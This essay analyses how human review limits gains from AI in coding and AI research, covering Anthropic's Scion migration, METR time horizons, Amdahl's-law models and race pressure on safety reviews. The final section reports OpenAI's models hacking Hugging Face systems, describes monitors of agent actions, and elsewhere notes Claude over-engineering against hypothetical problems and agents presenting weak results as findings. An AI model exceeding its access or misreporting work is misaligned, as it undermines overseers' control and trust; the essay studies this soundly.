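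Salesforce, a large business-software company, reduced the number of checks in a migration by combining similar pieces of work. The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* reports that AI agents moved 33 parts of an API to a new system in five pull requests, one of which covered 21 parts. The engineers added feedback from each round of review to the agents' rules, which made later attempts more accurate. The 231 days are the company's own estimate of the work in person-days, and the 13 days may be calendar time, so the comparison doesn't show how many human hours Salesforce saved.

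### Checking intent instead of lines

Anthropic may have made the most ambitious attempt to cut review hours. It merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Git, the standard program for storing code and tracking changes, couldn't handle the volume, and Anthropic called source control its "biggest development bottleneck". Seven people built a replacement for Git called Scion, along with a code-review tool and about half a dozen related systems, and moved the company to them within five months.

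Anthropic described the project in an October post, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Second Thoughts, the company says that team members still review every change to Scion, but now "examine the intent of the change" instead of reading every line. Reviewers ask what the change is for and whether it fits the design.

An engineer who knows the system can catch important errors without reading all the code. The engineers often had to tell Claude "no", for example when it broke a basic rule of the system to support a pattern that the team should never have allowed. They also had to stop it from complicating the design to guard against hypothetical problems.

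A reviewer who checks only intent will miss code that doesn't do what its author intended. A summary written by Claude won't mention faults Claude doesn't know about, so tests and machine review have to find them. Checking only intent therefore lowers v by leaving part of the check to other methods, and it is only as safe as they are.

In Scion's case they seem to be quite strong. Anthropic calls it one of the best-tested codebases its engineers have worked on, with simulations of the whole system and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs). Second Thoughts points out that Scion keeps its data in established storage services and says Anthropic could probably recover the data if a bug scrambled it. Scion also clearly works. Tasks that used to wait minutes for a copy of the code now get it in seconds. A similar project at Google took a larger team over four years,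 though it was harder in some ways. So seven people delivered a large finished system, which is better evidence of real output than a count of merged changes.

The rise from 2,500 to 30,000 merges a day is harder to interpret. At 10 minutes of human review per change, 2,500 changes a day would occupy about 52 people full-time, and 30,000 would occupy 625. The Scion team's rule covers only its own system, and the Claude Code team already leaves the outer layers of its product to machine review. In June, Anthropic had named human review as a new bottleneck. Unless its review hours also grew twelvefold in a few months, people now spend much less time on each merged change. Even if those hours doubled, the time per change would have fallen to a sixth of what it was.

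A merge is also weaker evidence than it used to be that a change works. According to *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, hundreds or thousands of changes can merge while a single set of tests runs, so Anthropic has put more effort into testing between merge and deployment. Some of the 30,000 changes will therefore turn out to be faulty after Anthropic has counted them, and the number of accepted results has probably grown by less than a factor of twelve.

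Anthropic has raised the limit that human review places on its output, but it hasn't shown that the same number of experts can check twelve times as much work to the same standard. For Scion, the testing and the engineers' knowledge of the system make the added risk look modest. For the company as a whole, the merge figures don't measure how many faults get through. Anthropic could estimate this by having engineers read a random sample of merged changes line by line. If they read 1,000 and found 50 faulty, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. At an hour each, that would take 1,000 hours, which is practical as an occasional measurement.

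Other firms also report higher output with less human checking. At Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, throughput rose 2.5-fold. How much its engineers delegated changed most after Anthropic released a new model in February 2026, when the engineers stopped supervising every step. The better model and the lighter supervision came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

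Salesforce reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 79% in a year and completed work items by 51%, while incidents fell by 5%. That means about 19% more pull requests per completed item, the same gap that Chen and Stratton's November figures imply. If the incident figure is right, Salesforce merged far more changes without more failures. But that figure comes from the company's own monitoring, and outsiders can't verify it.

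Anthropic's approach may also be too expensive for most firms to copy. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it uses far more AI computation on internal development than others could realistically pay for. A firm that reads fewer lines but can't afford as much testing and machine review will let more errors through. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) warns that faster source control alone leaves changes waiting for validation, security review or deployment. GitLab sells tools for these stages, but its warning is consistent with Anthropic's experience with the API, whose first version took a week to write and months to validate.

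## What does the limit mean for forecasts of month-long AI tasks?

Claude wrote a first version of the core of Anthropic's new API in about a week, but engineers needed months to get it ready for use. Forecasts of long AI tasks often treat the capability date and the delivery date as the same, though they were far apart in that project. The capability date is when a model can complete a task of a given length half the time. The delivery date is when organisations get many such tasks done, with results that have passed review.

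Review time doesn't directly affect the capability date. It could delay the delivery date by years or hardly at all, depending mostly on how long an expert needs to check a month of work.

### What the forecasts count

Anthropic's 2027 forecast for tasks that take a person weeks gives a capability date, because it extends METR's 50% time horizon. The short news item *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) interprets METR's trend as pointing to month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

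METR's chart is based on AI succeeding half the time, which is a low standard for work that people have to rely on. Gary Marcus, a critic of many claims about AI progress, makes this objection, and his *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99% success. A Forecasting Research Institute question uses a stricter standard of 80% success, but it covers tasks of only 8 hours.

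METR also publishes 80% horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Claude Mythos Preview's at about 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. That is a gap of at least two doublings. If horizons double every four months, as they have recently, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of a given length comes at least eight months after one that succeeds half the time.

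Other forecasts aren't based on task length. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an "automated coder" by mid-2028; he previously expected it in late 2029. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI. This is closer to a forecast of when AI will deliver finished work, because a company that still needed its engineers to check the AI's code wouldn't make that choice. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. His forecast assumes that human review will no longer limit the work, since no human would be checking it.

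### Where METR's measurements stop

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks behind its published horizons. A month is more than ten times as long, or 3.4 doublings. If the horizon started at 16 hours in April 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach a month around the middle of 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a month in spring 2028.

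Even the starting point is uncertain. METR estimates a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value was 66 hours, the four-month pace would have produced a month-long horizon in July 2026. If it was 5 hours, the same pace would produce one in October 2027, 15 months later.

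The interval is so wide because the strongest models solve some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks are left to show the limits of their abilities. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. About a month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated.

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

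Tests like this one need human review, which METR's automatically scored tasks largely avoid. Timing people on long tasks is also slow. Having three professionals attempt each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 15,000 hours, or seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. METR will probably have to estimate many of the human times instead of measuring them.

METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that definition, some of the most impressive reports of AI work describe many shorter tasks rather than one long one. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of API errors. The engineer overseeing it thought the work would have taken a person four years, or about ten hours per fix. If the fixes were mostly independent,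 20 reviewers could have checked 40 each. Dividing up the review of a single month-long result would be much harder, because its parts depend on one another.

### How AI does on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish AI's success rates on their own staff's work, and these are much lower than METR's time horizons suggest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

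AI that can carry out a task may still fail at it more often than not. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents succeeded on their own at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March.

A METR-style curve fitted to these figures gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend but starts much lower. At this pace, the horizon would reach a month around May 2029, about two years later than METR's four-month trend implies.

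This calculation is rough because it draws each curve through only two points. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If they learned to avoid tasks the agents fail, success rates would rise even if the agents didn't improve.

Naam goes further and calls the well-known charts "badly misleading". He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools.

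Some of that gap exists because the professionals METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer or a new hire. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field well can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap to about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. The rest is probably because real work is messier than a test with clear instructions.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to expect a later capability date for ordinary work than METR's chart suggests. It is weaker evidence that month-long tasks are very far off, since the 50% figures at OpenAI are rising quickly. But forecasters have already been too optimistic at least once. In the fast scenario that the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI would by now be doing software tasks that take people months. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for today's best models from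 Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that works on AI safety.

### What one reviewer can deliver

At the capability date, half of all month-long outputs pass review, so the acceptance rate q is 0.5. In this example, a reviewer spends all 167 hours of her month checking such outputs. The AI always has another one ready, she needs no time to write instructions, and rejecting a bad output takes her as long as accepting a good one.

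| Time to check one month-long output | Review share (v) | Outputs checked per month | Accepted results per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 hours | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 hours | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 16.7 hours | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 hours | 0.024 | 42 | 21 |

Without AI, she would finish one such task a month. The same model, reaching the same horizon on the same date, therefore adds nothing or 20 extra results, depending on how long she takes to check each one.

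The forecast depends mostly on whether checking time grows with the length of the task. If a check always takes a tenth of the time the reviewer would need to do the task herself, her output with AI can be at most five times her unaided output, for both 10-hour and month-long tasks. Longer horizons then change the kind of work she can delegate but don't raise that limit. If a check always takes 4 hours, the limit rises from 1.25 times her unaided output for 10-hour tasks to 21 times for month-long ones, so longer horizons are enough on their own to bring large gains.

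A short, fixed check is realistic when a score is enough to judge the result. In an Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent about a week on it. Reading the score took almost no time. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and no one could have learned that from the score. Anyone who wanted to use the method would have needed a much longer check.

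METR's description of a typical long task suggests that checking does take longer as tasks get longer. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A reviewer who wasn't there has to reconstruct some of that history. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision even on shorter tasks, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

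Neither example settles the question, and neither does the 27% review share from GDPval, because those tasks took people about seven hours. Most month-long professional work probably falls somewhere between the two assumptions. Tests can check some of the output in a fixed time, but the time needed to check the rest grows with the amount of it.

The reviewer can deliver more results than the table shows if bad outputs are easy to spot. Suppose accepting a good output takes 16.7 hours, but she can reject a bad one after 2 hours, when she finds the first serious fault. She then delivers 8.9 results a month instead of five. However, faults in long projects may not be that obvious, and a bad output that looks good can take longer to judge than a good one.

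Her expertise can make AI less useful. If a task takes a newcomer 167 hours and her 50, she could finish 3.3 of them a month alone. If she checks AI's work instead, at 16.7 hours per check, she still delivers five a month, but that is only 1.5 times what she could do alone. If she were ten times as fast as the newcomer, checking a task would take as long as doing it herself, and using the AI would halve her output. METR's month-long tasks are therefore not the same as a month of an experienced employee's work.

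### How review delays a single project

Waiting for reviewers can also slow a project that needs few review hours. Suppose a project takes a team 30 days. An AI could do the work in 2 days, but it stops five times for review, and each review takes 3 days to come back. The project then takes 17 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would need 15 days, which is only twice as fast.

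Most of the 3 days may be spent waiting for the reviewer. If she works for 3 hours at each stop, a project takes 15 hours of her time, and she can handle about 11 projects a month by keeping six or seven going at once. If she used to finish one a month, her employer would get about 11 times as many completed projects, while each customer's project would take a little over half as long as before. Hiring another reviewer could shorten the waiting, but not the 3 hours of work.

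The organisation could instead remove the stops and check only the final result. Suppose each of the five stages succeeds 87% of the time, so the whole project succeeds about half the time. If reviewers check every stage and the AI repeats the ones that fail, the project takes 19.5 days on average. If reviewers instead spend 3 days checking the result of each full run, the AI needs two runs on average, but the project takes only 10 days.

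However, this assumes a reviewer can check the whole project as quickly as one stage. If the final review takes 15 days because there is five times as much to check, the average rises to 34 days, longer than the team needed without AI. Checking only at the end is faster if the final review takes less than about 7.7 days. So the calendar time of long projects also depends on how review time grows with project length.

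### Estimating the delay

The gap between the capability date and the delivery date depends on how far the review share has to fall and how quickly it does. Call the review share at the capability date v0, and the share at which delivery in quantity becomes possible v1. If the review share halves every D months, then after t months it is v0 × 2^(−t/D). Setting this equal to v1 and solving for t gives

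delay = D × log2(v0/v1)

The logarithm is the number of times the review share has to halve, which is two for a fall from 0.2 to 0.05. At an acceptance rate of 50%, that fall would raise the reviewer's output from 2.5 month-long results per month to 10. If each halving takes 12 months, the delay is 24 months, so a capability date in mid-2027 would mean a delivery date in mid-2029.

These inputs are hypothetical. The delay would be one year if the review share halved every 6 months, and six years if it halved every 3 years. If the share never fell below 0.05, a firm that needed a smaller share would have to find more reviewers or do without the extra work.

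An organisation can also shorten the delay in ways the formula leaves out. With twice as many qualified reviewers, it could deliver the same amount at a review share of 0.1, and the delay would drop from 24 months to 12. If better models raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 90%, each reviewer could deliver 10 results a month at a review share of 0.09, and the delay would be about 14 months.

Some evidence suggests that the acceptance rate is rising fast. Anthropic says its staff have had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the most complex tasks. Taken at face value, the rise in Claude's success rate on open-ended coding tasks from 26% to 76% cuts the checking time per accepted result to about a third, even if each check takes as long as before. Further improvement can't save as much again, because going from 76% to 100% would cut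 the remaining checking time by only about a quarter.

GDPval's 27% and METR's figure of less than 8% for its own staff come from different kinds of work and different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the review share is falling. The share may also rise when people delegate harder tasks. To measure the trend, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the outputs of successive models on the same long tasks, then record how long the reviewers take and which faults they miss.

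### Could people stop checking?

The strongest objection is that a sufficiently reliable AI wouldn't need checking. People already use calculators and compilers without examining each result. If AI became that reliable on month-long projects, the review share would fall to nearly zero at once instead of halving each year.

METR's 50% horizon is little help in predicting when that might happen. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and the results would depend heavily on a few broken tasks. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

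If the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, a gap of two doublings between 50% and 80% success implies a gap of about 6.6 doublings between 50% and 99%. A model with a month-long horizon at 50% would reach 99% only on tasks of about 1.7 hours. At one doubling every four months, models would need a little over two more years to do month-long tasks with 99% success. This estimate relies on extending a curve far beyond the data METR fitted it to, so it mainly shows that high reliability could come years after models first reach a month-long horizon.

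How reliable the AI must be before people can stop checking its work depends on how much harm a missed fault does. Suppose a check takes 16.7 hours and always finds the fault. If repairing a fault after release takes 167 hours, checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of outputs are faulty. If the repair takes 1,000 hours, the threshold is 1.7%. Repair time is the wrong measure for faults that could injure people or expose private data, and an organisation might reasonably keep checking for these even at the lowest error rate it could realistically demonstrate.

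A firm would then need a track record to show that its AI's fault rate is below the threshold. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of outputs are faulty, reviewers would have to check 29 outputs and find no faults. At 16.7 hours each, this would take one reviewer about three months. For the 1.7% threshold, they would need 178 faultless outputs and about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one reviewer's work. A single fault would lengthen the test considerably.

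The record would have to come from the same kind of projects that the firm wants to stop checking, since success at rewriting old programs is weak evidence of success at designing new ones. The checks would also have to be thorough enough to find faults that a test suite misses. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of their projects' conventions.

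Firms may also be slow to act on a good record. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new autonomy record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. That caution is reasonable when the record comes from someone else's tasks, but it would be harder to defend if a firm had checked 178 of its own projects and found nothing wrong.

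By then, the firm might be using a different model. AI companies now release new models every few months, and a single reviewer would need 18 months to check 178 projects. Six reviewers could do it in three months. The firm could extend some of its trust to a successor that did better on the same tests, but it would have to keep checking a sample of the new model's work in case it failed in new ways.

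## What does the limit mean for forecasts of faster AI research?

If AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and may speed up the research again. Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress rely on this loop and often start from uplift, the gain in output from using AI. Human review can limit uplift, but AI research also needs ideas and computing power, so review is only one of several possible limits.

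### Amdahl's law for a research project

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The team spends 40 days writing code, 20 reviewing code and results, 20 choosing what to try next, and 20 waiting for compute. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the stages don't overlap.

| What changes | Length of the project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding takes no time | 60 days | 1.67 |
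| Coding takes no time, and review takes half as long | 50 days | 2 |
| Coding and review both take no time | 40 days | 2.5 |
| Coding takes no time, but review takes twice as long | 80 days | 1.25 |

If coding took no time, halving review time would raise the speedup from 1.67 to 2. Halving either the time spent choosing directions or the time spent waiting for compute would have the same effect. A laboratory that stopped reviewing altogether would reach a speedup of 2.5, and could go further only by shortening one of those other two stages.

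Review becomes the main limit if AI makes it take longer. If the AI's code and results take twice as long to review as the team's own did, review takes up half of the remaining 80 days.

These limits are less firm than the table suggests, because a laboratory can choose experiments that need less compute or run several projects at once. If it runs several, its total compute limits how many experiments it can finish. If researchers prepare four times as many experiments as before but the chips can run only 1.5 times as many, the laboratory finishes 1.5 times as many, even though each researcher could truthfully report preparing four times as many.

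### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between how much individuals produce and how fast the laboratory advances. According to the company's June essay, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

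Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the company's internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The company had given a similar estimate in a risk report a month earlier. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

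Human review could explain part of why eight times the merged code brought less than twice the progress. Reading code leaves researchers less time for other research, and they also have to judge the results of experiments before they build on them. Slow code review can't explain the gap, because merged code has already passed whatever review Anthropic requires. A queue for code review would instead have reduced the eightfold figure.

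METR's July note on uplift at Anthropic offers a way to estimate the size of this effect. Its author, Thomas Kwa, gives his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with him. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. In his simplest model, eight times the code then makes a researcher 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as productive. To get from there to the laboratory's progress, he uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

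progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, 2.83 times the labour gives 1.77 times the progress, just short of doubling. By the same formula, the staff's estimate of four times the output would give 2.14 times the progress. A slight overestimate by the staff would therefore be enough for both of Anthropic's findings to be right. Anthropic expects that the true figure in March was somewhat below four.

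If review took up a fifth of the researchers' time before AI, and AI had made it eight times as productive too, researcher productivity would rise from 2.83 to 4.3 times its original level. Progress would rise from 1.77 to 2.2 times the original rate, which is more than a doubling but still far below eight times. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiplications, review accounts for about 15% of the gap between 1.77 and 8, compute for 62%, and the researchers' other work for the remaining 23%.

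The share of the gap that review explains is a rough guess because it depends on the assumption that review takes a fifth of researchers' time. If review took two-fifths, it would explain about 30% of the gap. In the model, extra code can also partly make up for a shortage of review. Review would explain more of the gap in work where people have to check every result.

Some of the gap may be because the extra code is worth less. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate, its true code output rose 4.4-fold and, by the same formulas, progress is about 1.5 times as fast as before. People also write programs they don't need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between all the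 tasks in a project. Some people may also write more code because it has become fun.

Anthropic's April estimate of how much AI speeds up its progress was hard to check because the company hadn't published its method. For Claude Opus 5.5, an outside group, METR (2026), had 10 working days of access before the model's release and examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research or would do so now. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic could edit it in between.

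### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic also began to publish how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where AI "collaborates" under close direction.

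Even with such a fast rise, the pace of progress may not have doubled. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. The work Claude collaborates on would raise that figure, and the time researchers spend supervising it would lower it. The index measures how the work is divided, not how many human hours it takes. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records, so an outside check would make the 26% more convincing.

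In OpenAI's figures from September, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took agents 4 to 8 hours. Suppose each task would take a person 6 hours to do herself, and she spends an hour helping the agent on half of them. Her help then averages half an hour per task, which alone limits her speedup to a factor of 12. The limit is lower if she also has to watch the agent to notice when it needs help.

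Choosing research directions may become faster too. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before a researcher went off course, and asked several Claude models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

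But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better in about 42% of cases. Researchers would still have to judge each suggestion, because they rarely know beforehand when their next step will be a poor one.

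### Judging open-ended research

Most tests of AI research use problems that a program can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts to judge whole papers. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

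They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, which corresponds to the free coding in the invented project. They failed at the research itself, testing their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presenting weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures.

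Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such papers would pass. Even if 78% of them were good enough, both would be rejected about one time in 20. The low scores and the reasons for them are better evidence that the acceptance rate was low. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues have released the materials for one of the papers so that others can judge it. The models date from mid-2026, so newer ones may do better.

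The experts in the experiment took days to grade each paper, after they had spent months on the same question. If a project took them three months and grading took three days, reviewing a paper would take about 5% as long as the project. Delegating would save time if more than one paper in 20 passed. But these reviewers already knew what a good answer looked like. A laboratory wants AI to answer questions that nobody has answered yet, and its reviewers would probably need longer.

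AI reviewers could have saved the experts' time in this case. The agents put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Since neither paper was good, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

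Sending the papers to a conference instead would save the laboratory review time, but conference decisions are unreliable. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

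### What the forecasts assume about checking

In the future that Anthropic considers most likely, people still set directions and judge results. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, a 100-fold to 1,000-fold uplift. By Amdahl's formula, a 100-fold uplift is possible only if directing and judging take at most 1% of the time that the whole job takes without AI. For a 1,000-fold uplift, the limit is 0.1%.

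Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic puts direction-setting alone at a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction were 5%, the limit would be 20. To reach 100, people would have to spend much less time on each result, or companies would have to move to work that needs less human judgement. Anthropic expects people and AI to build systems that verify AI's output, but it doesn't estimate how much time these systems would save.

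In a more extreme scenario, AI designs its own successors, and the pace depends only on compute and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it better. People would mostly oversee and verify the work of an expanding "virtual lab". Anthropic doesn't say whether the lab's work would pause for their review. If it would, review hours still limit the pace. Otherwise, people may discover a fault only after AI has built several later models on the faulty work.

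Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how strongly more research effort speeds up improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. c is how much more capable models become as algorithms get more efficient. They estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Finally, e is the increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

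Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI raised productivity. If productivity has since grown fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, it grew by an estimated 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, it would have had to grow about ninefold over the same period.

Cunningham and colleagues think four times is very likely too high. If research effort had instead doubled over those 16 points, the most that seems consistent with Anthropic's progress figures, it would have grown by about 4.4% per point. This assumes that progress rises in proportion to effort. They also expect the return per point to be growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

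Cunningham and colleagues' model has no separate term for human review. It treats human labour as a single input that could become a bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of research. But they expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to verify, such as making trained models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which are harder to verify.

This difference could produce a temporary burst of progress. Suppose two parts of a model's training each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only the part that a program can score. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original compute. Further improvements to that part can never bring the total below 50%. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of time. Research would then slow down until AI could help with the harder part too.

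The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts of acceleration on uplift. According to METR, its model combines labour and compute in roughly the same way as the formula with the exponents 0.55 and 0.45. A formula of that kind can represent slow review only as lower uplift. The "automated coder" that Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, expects by mid-2028 would also take over code review. If code makes up half of the review in the invented project, it would double that project's speed. Further speedup would require either more compute or AI that can also judge results and choose directions.

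Naam estimates that AI succeeds reliably only on real tasks that take a few minutes. This estimate matters most for research where people have to find the failures. An AI that fails nine times out of ten can still speed up research if a program scores every attempt.

### Review as a safety requirement

A laboratory may want people to check AI research even if the research could go faster without them. Besides checking whether a result is right, reviewers can check whether a model could cause harm, which can happen before the model is released. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

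One way to make such a review binding is to require a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI could help write it, but if people have to be convinced before the run starts, the run has to wait while they examine the case. That delay is part of the protection because it gives them a chance to stop the run.

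People can't check every action of an AI agent. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to people, or about one for every 100,000 hours of agent work. A few people can handle 50 cases a week, so human time doesn't limit the agents here. The published figures don't show how many serious cases the automatic systems miss, so we can't tell whether reviewing 50 is enough.

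As AI gets faster, a laboratory gives up more progress by keeping a thorough human review. If it reviews each new model for 10 working days before using it for further research, a rival that skips the review gains 10 working days of research with each model.

| Time to develop the next model | Time including the review | Speed of the rival that skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 70 days | 1.17 times as fast |
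| 10 days | 20 days | 2 times as fast |
| 1 day | 11 days | 11 times as fast |

A careful laboratory can accept being a little behind at the slow pace, but at the fastest pace it would fall 10 models behind while completing one. So the pressure to drop the review would be greatest when AI was doing most of the research and people understood it least.

Limited compute reduces this pressure. If each model also needs 30 days of training that AI can't shorten, the laboratory in the last row takes 41 days and its rival takes 31, so the rival is only 1.3 times as fast. The laboratory could reduce the rival's lead further by doing part of the review during training. Laboratories therefore have more room for human checking in forecasts where compute limits progress.

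Laboratories could also agree to keep human review. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads, but expects that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A promise to review every model would need verification too, because a competitor could break it without outsiders noticing.

The heads of AI companies disagree about who should enforce such limits. Ghaffary reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators. President Trump rejected new rules.

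*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. If its competitors did the same, each company could learn whether the others wait for their reviews. But the evaluators' time would be limited too. METR's 10 working days with Claude Opus 5.5 are a small part of a development cycle that lasts months. If a new model came out every two weeks, a test of that length would last until the next model was ready, and a team testing several laboratories would fall behind.
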